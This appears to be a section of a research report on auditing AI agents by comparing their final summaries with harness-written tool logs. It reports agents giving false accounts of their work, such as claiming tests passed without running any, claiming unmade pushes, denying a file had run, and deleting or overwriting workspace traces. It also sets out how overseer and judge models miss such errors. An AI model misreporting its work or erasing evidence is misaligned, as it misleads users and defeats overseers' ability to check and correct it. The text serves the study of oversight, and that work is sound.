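Someone who delegates a job to an agent and returns to a summary relies on that summary to learn what the agent did and what the tools returned. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared final reports with tool logs from real programming sessions. The typical session had 59 tool calls, and the typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

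A summary has to leave out most of the work, so a low percentage isn't a fault in itself. Some claims were more serious. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it ran no tests and only read files and searched the test files for text. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push. In the part of *AgentSWE* where coding agents modified existing agents, 33 runs delivered a working product. In 13 of them, the logs or output files contradicted at least one of the modified agent's claims.

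False claims also waste time when users do catch them. Yang, He and colleagues followed 286 such cases and found that fixing the problem typically took three more user messages and between five and six minutes of recorded agent time. A tenth of the cases took more than half an hour.

A person who has only the agent's summary can't detect a misquoted result such as Claude's 491. They can detect it by checking the raw tool log, because the harness, not the agent, writes that log.

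### What auditors can learn by asking

An auditor who asks a model which tools it trusts learns what the model is likely to tell users, who may act on it. If the model states both the tool's accuracy and its own, the auditor can also check whether it overrides the tool more often than those figures justify.

An auditor can't learn how often an agent follows a tool by asking how much the agent trusts it. The gap between stated and revealed trust reversed direction between the models of 2024 and those of 2026, so the auditor can't apply a fixed correction to the answer. Agents' behaviour also varies by task, so one statement about a tool can't cover every task. For example, agents accepted wrong logarithms far more readily than wrong sums from the same code executor.

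Agents may concede too readily when asked afterwards, so an admission is a good reason to check a claim but doesn't replace the check. Yang, He and colleagues started from 395 admitted claims, and for 56 of them they couldn't establish from the records what had happened.

Auditors would learn more by comparing every statement an agent makes about a tool with the log. In ToolFailBench, Soni instructed the judges to use only the list of executed calls to decide whether a model had called a tool, because a model can write "according to the price service" without having called it.

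Auditors can also plant wrong returns, as the experiments on adoption did, or, when testing an overseer, wrong verdicts. In the example above, the test passes a wrong output only 5 times in 1,000, so an auditor would wait a long time to estimate r from ordinary use. Giving the overseer 100 outputs known to be wrong, each with a false pass, would produce an estimate in one session. To be 95% confident that an agent adopts fewer than 5% of such errors, an auditor needs 59 independent runs with no adoptions. The auditor should also include correct but surprising returns, to catch an agent that ignores its tools.

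The third measurement is the no-tool baseline, which distinguishes an overseer that could have judged correctly without the tool from one that had no other information. The comparison is only useful if the agent that has the tool uses it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which an agent took 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Comparing that run with a no-tool run would not have measured the tool's effect.

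### The case for reading the logs

Someone could object that most of this is unnecessary when the log is complete. The harness records every call and return as it happens, and a few lines of code can compare a quoted number with the recorded one. That check would have caught the difference between 492 and 491. An overseer who reads the log has little need to know what the agent says it trusts.

There is good evidence for this view when the comparison is narrow. *SynthTools* (2025) used a language model to check whether a tool's response fitted the call, and included deliberate mismatches in the test. The model was right in 680 of 698 cases and raised no false alarms. An updated version of *DREAMS* (2025), an agent system for simulating materials, tested its judges on 145 tool calls, some with one planted defect. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 5 defects and raised 2 false alarms, and Claude Fable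 5 missed 3 and raised 1. In both projects, the developers had first refined the judge's instructions using difficult examples, so the judges might miss new kinds of error more often.

Log checks also work fairly well on whole reports. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the record of the work, guided by their list of common kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when it had the same records but was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, so access to the log was not enough, even for a strong model.

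Other models read logs less well. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether the logs supported claims that simple rules couldn't match. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67%, while a human coder accepted 36%. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests models as judges of research agents. The best judge scored 54.5% when judging agents' tool use and 47.5% when judging their final reports. An overseer model that reads logs is also using a tool, and it can misread or disregard the logs.

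Tool logs are a limited check because they record what a tool returned, which may be false. Comparing the agent's answer with the log can show that the agent overruled or misquoted a correct result, but not that it accepted a wrong one. To detect that, the overseer needs to check the result against a second source, or plant a known error in the tool's output and see whether the agent accepts it.

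Many claims also go beyond what any single tool output shows. In one case from Yang, He and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and told the user it was "already on that PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project). The log correctly showed that the push had succeeded. But someone had merged the pull request more than an hour before the fix existed, so the merged version didn't contain it. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to check the state of the pull request itself.

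Finally, the agent must not be able to access the log. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* placed agents in workspaces where a local file could run in place of the software module a program was supposed to load.

The file ran in 62 trials of this 2026 study, and the agents mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports. One agent claimed the file had never run, although it had run 19 times. In some trials, agents deleted or overwrote the trace the file had left in the workspace. A reviewer who inspected only the finished workspace would have missed it, but separate file-system logs still held the evidence.
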